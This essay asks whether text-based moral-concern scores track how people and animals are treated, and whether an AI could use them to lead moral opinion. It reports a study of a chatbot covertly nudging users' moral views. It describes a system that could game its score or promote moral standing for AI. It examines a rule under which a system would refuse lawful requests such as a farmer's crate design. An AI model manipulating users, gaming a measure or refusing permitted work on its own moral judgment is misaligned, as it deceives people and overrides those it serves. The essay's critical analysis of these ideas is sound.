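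Many of the study's results also lose significance when the researchers compare each company with itself in other years instead of with its competitors. We can therefore conclude that a company's inclusive language is a poor guide to the makeup of its staff, but not that companies treat people worse after they start using it. The makeup of a workforce is also an imperfect measure of treatment, since a company can hire many women and underpay them.

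### Animals after 1980

In American texts, domesticated animals became more associated with feeling relative to wild animals, especially after 1980. The table shows the difference Ash and colleagues measured alongside rounded slaughter counts from the US Department of Agriculture for the middle year of each decade.

| Decade | Experience: domesticated minus wild animals | Pigs killed (millions) | Cattle killed (millions) | Chickens killed (billions) |
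|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 0.030 | 84 | 36 | 4 |
| 1990s | 0.036 | 96 | 36 | 7 |
| 2000s | 0.062 | 104 | 32 | 9 |
| 2010s | 0.075 | 115 | 29 | 9 |

The language score rose to two and a half times its earlier level, while the number of pigs killed each year grew by more than a third. The American population also grew by about a third, so the number of pigs killed per person barely changed. Cattle deaths fell, largely because people switched from beef to chicken. Replacing beef with chicken kills more animals for the same amount of meat, since one steer provides as much as more than a hundred chickens.

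Slaughter counts don't show how the animals lived, and official figures on confinement are patchy. The department has no continuous series on crates going back to 1980, but its 2012 survey found about three quarters of pregnant sows in individual stalls, where they can't turn around. Laying hens have done better, with the share living outside cages rising from about 4% in 2010 to about 40% in 2024, after several states banned cages and many food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

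Much of the rise may come from warmer writing about pets, so these figures can't show that Americans write insincerely about animals. Animal welfare groups estimate that shelters killed several million unwanted pets a year in the early 1980s and about one million a year by the late 2010s. The score may therefore have tracked a real improvement in the treatment of pets and had nothing to do with farm animals. Ash and colleagues could check this by scoring "cat", "dog" and "kitten" separately from "cow", "pig", "lamb", "sheep" and "goat".

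### When the standard rises

A researcher can also miss a real improvement. Much of what we know about how governments treat people comes from reports whose writers may become stricter over time. Political scientists code the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department into scores, and those scores were roughly flat for 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that monitors had begun to look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse.

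The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. Coders rated torture there as frequent in 1981, less frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. The last change could reflect either more torture or a report with six times as much detail. Courts also became stricter. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called only inhuman and degrading treatment.

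Fariss's model separates treatment from strictness in five steps:

1. Assume that each country has a hidden level of respect for people's physical safety in each year, usually close to the level of the year before.
2. Collect thirteen indicators. Eight are scores that researchers coded from monitors' reports, and five are yes-or-no records of extreme events such as genocide and political executions.
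3. Give each indicator thresholds, which determine how bad treatment has to be for a country to get a certain score.
4. Keep the thresholds for the extreme events fixed, but let the thresholds for the report-based scores drift from year to year.
5. Find the hidden levels and thresholds that best fit all the data together.

For country *i*, year *t* and a report-based indicator *j*, the probability of a score of *k* or lower is

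$$P(y_{itj}\le k)=F(\alpha_{tjk}-\beta_j\theta_{it})$$

Here θ is the hidden level of respect, β is how closely the indicator tracks it, α is the threshold for that year, and *F* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Low scores mean more abuse. Suppose a country's treatment of prisoners never changes, so βθ stays at 0, while the threshold for "frequent torture" drifts from −1 to 1. The chance that coders rate its torture as frequent then rises from 27% to 73%.

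Drifting thresholds fitted the data much better than fixed ones. The difference was about 1,300 on a standard measure that penalizes complicated models, where a difference of 10 is already substantial. The standards used in reports had become stricter for torture and killing but not for political imprisonment, as one would expect, because Amnesty had focused on political prisoners from the start. In the adjusted scores, respect for human rights worsened until the late 1970s and then improved.

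The adjustment also reversed the result for the torture convention. Ratification was associated with worse treatment in the unadjusted scores but better treatment in the adjusted ones, although the new association was statistically weak (p = 0.098). *The Changing Standard of Accountability* reports a positive association for UN human rights treaties more generally. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui used unadjusted scores based on reports, so part of the growing gap they found may reflect stricter monitoring.

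Fariss's critics object mainly to the fixed baseline. David Cingranelli, who helped create one of the report-based datasets, and Mikhail Filippov argued in 2018 that rare mass killings drive the whole trend. When they replaced the scores for torture, imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, the model produced the same improvement. When they weighted all the indicators about equally, the improvement disappeared. Fariss answered that their critique contained many factual errors and gave little evidence that standards had stayed constant.

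Fariss has the better case that standards rose, since the Guatemala reports and the European court's ruling show it directly. The critics' experiment with random numbers seriously weakens the claim that treatment improved in all respects. Governments probably do commit fewer mass killings than they did in the 1970s. But the model assumes that all kinds of repression reflect one hidden level, and a government that stops massacring its opponents may keep torturing them.

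### A lead or a lasting gap

Defenders of text scores can reply that a gap between language and treatment might be an early stage of progress, because people usually have to describe a practice as wrong before they can organize against it. Ash and colleagues suggest that language also changed first in the case of animals. By the time Congress passed a law on humane slaughter in 1958, American texts already associated feeling detectably more with domesticated animals than with wild ones. The researchers propose that language might help predict future changes in law.

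Some animal welfare laws came before the change in language. Ash and colleagues treat the 1958 law as the first animal welfare legislation, but Congress had already required railroads to unload livestock for rest, food and water in 1873. In that decade, their score showed no difference between domesticated and wild animals. Congress also passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966, 14 years before the score began to rise steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they may have detected the work of advocates rather than a change in what most people thought.

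Looking back from a successful law is also a biased way to test the idea, because writers have taken up many causes that never led to one. A fair test would start with all the beings whose language scores rose and ask how many later got better treatment. If *L* is the language score, *T* is a treatment indicator and *k* is a delay chosen in advance, a researcher could estimate

$$T_{t+k}=a+b\,T_t+c\,L_t+\text{error}$$

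If language leads, *c* should be positive, meaning the language score helps predict later treatment even when we know current treatment. The researcher should also reverse the equation, putting later language on the left, to see whether treatment leads instead.

Baker and colleagues ran a similar test, since a company that talks about diversity might be planning to hire more diverse staff. Among companies with similar current diversity, the overall share of women and non-white employees was 0.07 percentage points lower at diversity washers than at other companies a year later. Among the most junior employees, whom a company can replace fastest, it was 1.4 percentage points lower after three years. These differences are small, but the shares should have been higher at diversity washers if their talk preceded more diverse hiring. The pattern was similar for up to five years.

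Comparing places would also help. If concern for hens rose in one state in 1990 and in another in 2005, and cages disappeared from each about twenty years later, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. A single national trend can't provide this evidence, because almost anything that grew after 1980 will seem to follow the change in language.

To conclude that the gap is temporary, we would also want to see people using inclusive language to win changes, rather than citing it year after year without success. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite the political scientist Daniel Thomas on the human rights commitments that Europe's socialist states made in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Thomas argues that these commitments were mostly empty, but that activists used them to pressure governments and helped bring about political change.

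### Pairing words with an indicator

The simplest safeguard is to publish every language score next to a measure of treatment. Here is an invented example for pigs in one country.

| Decade | Language: passages about pigs that say they are owed something for their own sake | Treatment: sows kept outside crates |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 10% | 60% |
| 1990s | 18% | 40% |
| 2000s | 30% | 30% |
| 2010s | 40% | 32% |
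| 2020s | 42% | 55% |

Data ending in the 2000s would show concern tripling while the share of sows outside crates fell by half. Including data through the 2020s suggests that changes in language may have come before changes in treatment. Language scores and treatment correlate at −0.35 within the same decade, but at 0.94 when each language score is matched with treatment two decades later. The second correlation is much weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on only three pairs, and unrelated numbers would produce one at least that strong about one time in five. Trying several delays would make a chance match even more likely.

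The most natural explanation is that crates spread, people objected, and farmers eventually had to remove some of them. Bad treatment would then have changed the language, which in turn led to better treatment. But sows in this country are still slightly worse off than they were in the 1980s, even though the language score has quadrupled.

Deaths are often the best indicator of how people are treated, because a death is hard to redefine. Researchers should usually compare death rates instead of totals, so that population growth isn't mistaken for worse treatment. For animals bred for meat, the number of deaths mostly reflects how much meat people buy. Confinement reflects more of what those animals go through, as long as its definition stays fixed. Space per animal is a better measure than "cage-free", since a barn without cages can still be overcrowded.

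Legal remedies matter more than legal rights. In the American South before the Civil War, killing a slave was a crime on paper, but courts generally didn't allow Black witnesses to testify against white defendants. Counting convictions would have revealed far more about how slaves were treated than counting statutes. Budgets are also useful, since a ban on crates for farm animals does little if the government pays no inspectors. But researchers have to check what the money buys, because a larger prison budget may only pay for more cells.

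It's safer to use several indicators, because people in power can replace a visible abuse with a hidden one. Fariss cites research on the Philippines, where the authorities began to make political opponents disappear to avoid public scrutiny of other abuses. A count of political prisoners might have fallen as a result.

For some beings, we have no good indicator of how they are treated. Slaveholders seldom kept full records of beatings, and nobody can observe how people will live in 2200. Governments record wild-caught fish by weight, so estimates of how many die each year range from about one trillion to more than two trillion. If the concern score for "fish" rises, we learn something about how people write about fish, but we can't reliably tell whether fewer fish suffer.

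## Using a text score to decide when an AI system should lead moral opinion

An AI system that always followed prevailing moral opinion would have told most people in 1750 that slavery was acceptable. Someone who trusts the idea of a widening moral circle could therefore propose that the system make an exception and favor a minority view if that view widens the circle. The reformers whom later generations vindicated also favored such views.

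Such a rule could have large effects, because chatbots can change people's moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot that was told to act as a neutral ethics coach but secretly nudge each person's rating of an immoral event toward the other end of a nine-point scale within five minutes. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) argues that even modest shifts in how people reason could add up across a society.

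### The procedure

Spelled out, the proposal has five steps:

1. Collect texts that express the prevailing view on a question and texts that express the minority view.
2. List the beings that the question affects.
3. Score how much concern each set of texts expresses for each being.
4. Subtract the prevailing score from the minority score for each being, and add up the differences.
5. If the total exceeds a threshold, favor the minority view. Otherwise, follow the majority.

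If *s* is the concern score and τ the threshold, the system departs from the majority when

$$\sum_e \big(s_e^{\text{minority}}-s_e^{\text{prevailing}}\big)>\tau$$

Favoring a view could mean anything from presenting it sympathetically to refusing a lawful request, such as a farmer's request for help designing crates.

Suppose texts by critics of crates score 0.6 for pigs and 0.3 for farmers, while prevailing texts score 0.2 and 0.5. The differences are +0.4 for pigs and −0.2 for farmers, which add up to 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the system follows the majority. But if the person who wrote the list forgot farmers, the total is 0.4 and the system sides with the critics. The outcome can therefore depend on who is on the list, and on the choice to add up the differences instead of, say, protecting whoever has the lowest score.

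### Abolitionists and eugenicists

The rule seems to work for abolition. The American Anti-Slavery Society's 1833 *Declaration of Sentiments* demanded immediate freedom for every slave in the United States. It held that every man has a right to his own body and to the protection of the law. It also opposed compensating planters, and said that if anyone deserved compensation, it was the slaves.

But eugenicists were also a minority once, and they wrote about future generations, whom others had overlooked. Eugenics was a movement to improve human heredity by influencing who had children. Francis Galton's *Eugenics* (1905) promised that people could do "providently, quickly, and kindly" what nature does ruthlessly. Galton wanted the idea to enter the national conscience "like a new religion", so that the "fittest races" would represent humanity.

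In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices upheld a law based on such ideas. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution whom officials had labeled feeble-minded. The opinion includes the sentence "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," but also a good deal of kindly language.

The table applies several text measures to phrases from the declaration and the opinion.

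| Measure | Abolitionists, 1833 | Supreme Court, 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalist minus communal words | "set free, and brought under the protection of law": 0 | "the act protects the patients from possible abuse": +25 points |
| Words of concern | "Help" appears twice, both times in connection with God | "Care" appears in "an inmate under his care" |
| Words for feeling | Slaves suffer "the pangs of hunger" | The operation causes no "serious pain" |
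| Comparisons with animals | Slaveholders treat slaves as "brute beasts" | None |
| Who gains, according to the writer | Slaves | Buck and society |

Holmes's opinion scores at least as well as the declaration on these measures. A measure of animal metaphors could flag the abolitionists because they mention beasts when condemning slaveholders. Labels for who benefits don't help if they record only the writer's claims, because Holmes repeats a lower court's finding that sterilization would promote Buck's own welfare.

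These phrases are short, and I chose them to show how the measures can fail. On the complete texts, the word count would probably favor the abolitionists, but largely because Holmes keeps using "order" and "law", which count as communal. One opinion also could not shift a word vector learned from millions of books, though a whole literature in the same style could.

A score for the writer's attitude toward patients would probably have flagged these texts, because "menace", "degenerate" and "manifestly unfit" are hostile words. But a summed score can still be positive if the texts express enough concern for society and future generations.

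Four checks would have caught the problem more reliably:

- **What the losers may refuse.** Holmes calls sterilization one of the "lesser sacrifices" that the state may demand. A labeler who recorded losses as well as gains would see that the same opinion lists Buck under both, and that it gives her no right to say no.
- **Whether the rule covers everyone.** Holmes compares sterilization to compulsory vaccination. But the vaccination rule in the case he cites covered adults generally, and the penalty for refusing was a five-dollar fine. Virginia's law covered only people in certain state institutions, and Holmes dismissed that objection as a "usual last resort".
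- **Whether the facts are right.** The claim about three generations included Buck's baby. A social worker had testified that the baby didn't look quite normal. The girl later made her school's honor roll.
- **What happened to people.** American states sterilized almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California, according to Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell*. A treatment indicator would have shown this, though too late for many of them.

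The abolitionists pass the first three tests. They rejected "the doing of evil that good may come", they demanded for slaves only what other people already had, and anyone could confirm much of their evidence in the laws of the slave states. Under abolition, planters would lose a privilege but keep their moral standing.

A eugenicist could reply that Buck wasn't competent to refuse. The first check therefore works only for someone who already thinks a disabled person's refusal counts, which was the point in dispute. The factual check is less open to this objection, because even a convinced eugenicist had reason to want better evidence about the baby. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Buck v. Bell*, later Supreme Court opinions have all but overturned the ruling, though never expressly.

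### Learning moral change from nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try a different approach, in which AI systems learn from history how values change. They worry that systems trained on present opinions will lock in present mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. For each of nine centuries, they trained a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's texts. The 18 resulting models stand in for people of the past.

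The researchers represent a model's values by asking it 5,104 questions, many of them dilemmas, and reducing the answers to 19 numbers. One number measures how strongly the model avoids deceiving people, for example, and another measures how much it values loyalty to a group. The cosine between two models' lists shows how similar their values are. None of the 19 numbers measures which beings a model cares about, so this method doesn't measure the moral circle.

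An AI system then faces three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, it sees each century's answers in turn and has to match that century's values. A perfect score is 8.
- In PG-Predict, it sees the same answers but gets more credit for resembling later centuries. A perfect score is 45.
- In PG-Coevolve, influence runs both ways. The researchers train the human stand-in on the next century's answers and also on the AI system's answers, then check how closely it resembles later centuries. A perfect score is again 45.

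The scoring rule for the last two tasks rewards being ahead of one's time. If *c*ₖ is a model's similarity to century *k*, its score at each step is

$$\sum_{m}\max_{k\ge m} c_k$$

If the similarities for three successive centuries are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0. If the order is reversed to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7.

The highest score on PG-Predict, 31.7, came from a method that makes no predictions and only retrains the system on each century's current values. Two methods that extrapolated from past changes scored 31.3 and 30.1 with the same training technique. Extrapolation scored slightly higher on PG-Coevolve (39.0 against 38.6). These results, which Qiu and colleagues call exploratory, give little reason to think that a system can foresee moral progress.

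The scoring rule treats later values as better, although the researchers describe their approach as value-neutral because they don't specify in advance which direction is progress. If the steps were decades instead of centuries, a system in 1900 would have scored well for predicting the spread of eugenics. With steps of a century, one twentieth-century model has to represent both eugenics and the civil rights movement.

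The historical models are also partly modern, because Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text and the researchers used another modern model to clean up the old texts and put them into modern English. When they asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the king, the response was that the king "is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval person. The researchers acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and that extrapolation can't easily produce new moral concepts.

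### What models make of animals

An AI system's own view of who matters could also affect its decisions, and that view can change with the question. In *Speciesism in AI*, seven models from 2024 and 2025 answered a questionnaire that measures speciesism, with 7 as the highest score. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, below the average of about 3.6 previously found among Americans. But when they had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always chose one human over a hundred dogs or pigs. Adults favored humans less strongly than the models did, and children aged 5 to 9 favored them much less.

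Mental ability may affect the models' choices more than species does. When the researchers described a human and a chimpanzee as equally capable, all seven models showed no preference, whereas people still chose the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven models chose the chimpanzee. This explanation is tentative, because describing mental abilities may itself have increased their effect on the models' choices.

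If it is right, it should worry anyone who wants such systems to lead moral opinion. Nearly all the models also strongly favored saving the more capable of two humans, while people favored this only weakly. A system like this could bring chimpanzees further into the moral circle while giving less weight to people like those Virginia sterilized.

A model's view of animals can also depend on what its developers train it to claim about itself. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes a model affirming its own consciousness from one denying it. They added this pattern to three small models while the models rated, from 0 to 10, how much mind various things have.

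| | People | Models, unaltered | Models, altered to claim consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 6.95 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 6.82 |
| Other natural things, such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 6.99 |

The unaltered models rated animals much lower than people did, and the altered models rated them higher. The altered models also rated everything else near 7, so this is not clearly a correction. In Kim and colleagues' results, natural things ended up 4.63 points above people's ratings, compared with 4.38 for chatbots. This doesn't quite support their suggestion that the models have an "AI-centric bias", which they based on chatbots and technology ending up furthest above people's ratings. A simpler explanation is that the change makes the models attribute mind to almost anything.

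A decision about how a chatbot should describe itself can change how much mind the chatbot attributes to a cow. Larger models may behave differently, but developers who use one to score texts should check for this effect.

### A score that the system can change

So far the texts have been independent of the system that uses the score. Once a system acts on the score, it can also affect the score in at least three ways.

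**Optimization.** A score can stop measuring moral concern once a system tries to raise it. A system that drafts farm manuals could raise the concern score for "pig" by adding "handle with care" to the instructions for slaughter. Even without such tricks, choosing the highest-scoring views favors those whose scores were raised by random error. If real improvement and random error contribute equally to the variation in scores, a view that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better.

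In *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues warn against optimizing a single flawed measure of progress and suggest combining several robust ones. This works if the measures have different flaws, but *Buck v. Bell* shows that they may share one. The word count, the concern score and the who-gains labels can all register protective language as protection.

Language models learn from human writing, and they now produce much of the text that people read and that future researchers would score. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models judge 116 short moral scenarios. Most judged violations of care and fairness to be more serious than Americans did, and violations of loyalty and authority to be less serious. The gap was generally larger for more capable models. Jetter's universalism score could therefore rise just because models wrote more of the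 books.

Work since *ProgressGym* has examined how such a loop could lock in present values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, find that the risk is greatest when alignment doesn't adapt as norms change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI system and *N* − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The system gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁, and each user gives the system's a weight λ₂. Each side treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

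$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. In the model, nobody ever corrects for the double counting, which is pessimistic. In real conversations with ChatGPT, users' messages became less diverse after some new versions came out, but more diverse in other cases. Feedback is therefore a plausible danger, but its strength is unclear.

Researchers could avoid much of it by scoring only texts from before chatbots became common. But then they couldn't detect any later change in people's views, including changes unrelated to AI.

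An AI system could also widen the moral circle to include itself. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants. Describing an AI system as sentient increased participants' moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did.

Suppose a system often writes that AI systems have feelings. Readers become more sympathetic and express that sympathy in their own writing, which raises the concern score for AI. Under the procedure, the system should then favor moral standing for AI. This can happen even if the system doesn't intend it. The safest rule is to bar a system from using the score on any question where AI systems would gain. If some AI systems do have feelings, this rule could delay people in recognizing it, but they could still reach that conclusion from other evidence.

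### A prompt for review

The score has a better case as a way to find views that deserve a closer look. Suppose, as before, that 80% of advances and 20% of other views widen the circle, but that only 5% of minority views are real advances. Among views that widen it, the share of advances is then

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.2}\approx 17\%$$

A system that acted on every flag would be wrong about five times in six, but for a reviewer with time to read, one good idea in six is an excellent rate. A developer who follows the majority by default and never looks for neglected views will probably entrench some mistakes too.

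Under this limited use, a flag would not change the system's answers. Reviewers would get the passages that produced the score, the factual claims the view depends on, and a list of who would be worse off if it were adopted. Some of the reviewers should belong to the group that would be worse off.

Review by officials alone isn't enough. Buck had a hearing and a guardian, and her case went through a board and three courts. Holmes cited these steps as proof that the state had carefully considered her rights. But her lawyer had once sat on the institution's board, and nobody with power over the outcome was ever likely to face sterilization.

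Opponents of using the score at all can argue that it adds little, since the checks that would have caught *Buck v. Bell* all require reading the opinion or investigating the facts. A number may also make reviewers less critical, and a developer under pressure may eventually skip the review. *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises a related concern that language models may settle on safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must give way, and "widening the moral circle" could easily become one.

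These objections rule out letting the system act on the score. They are weaker against using the score to choose which passages reviewers read from a large collection, since reviewers can't read everything. Developers could test whether the score helps by mixing the passages it selects with passages chosen at random, without telling reviewers which are which. If reviewers find as many neglected interests in the random passages, the score isn't worth using.
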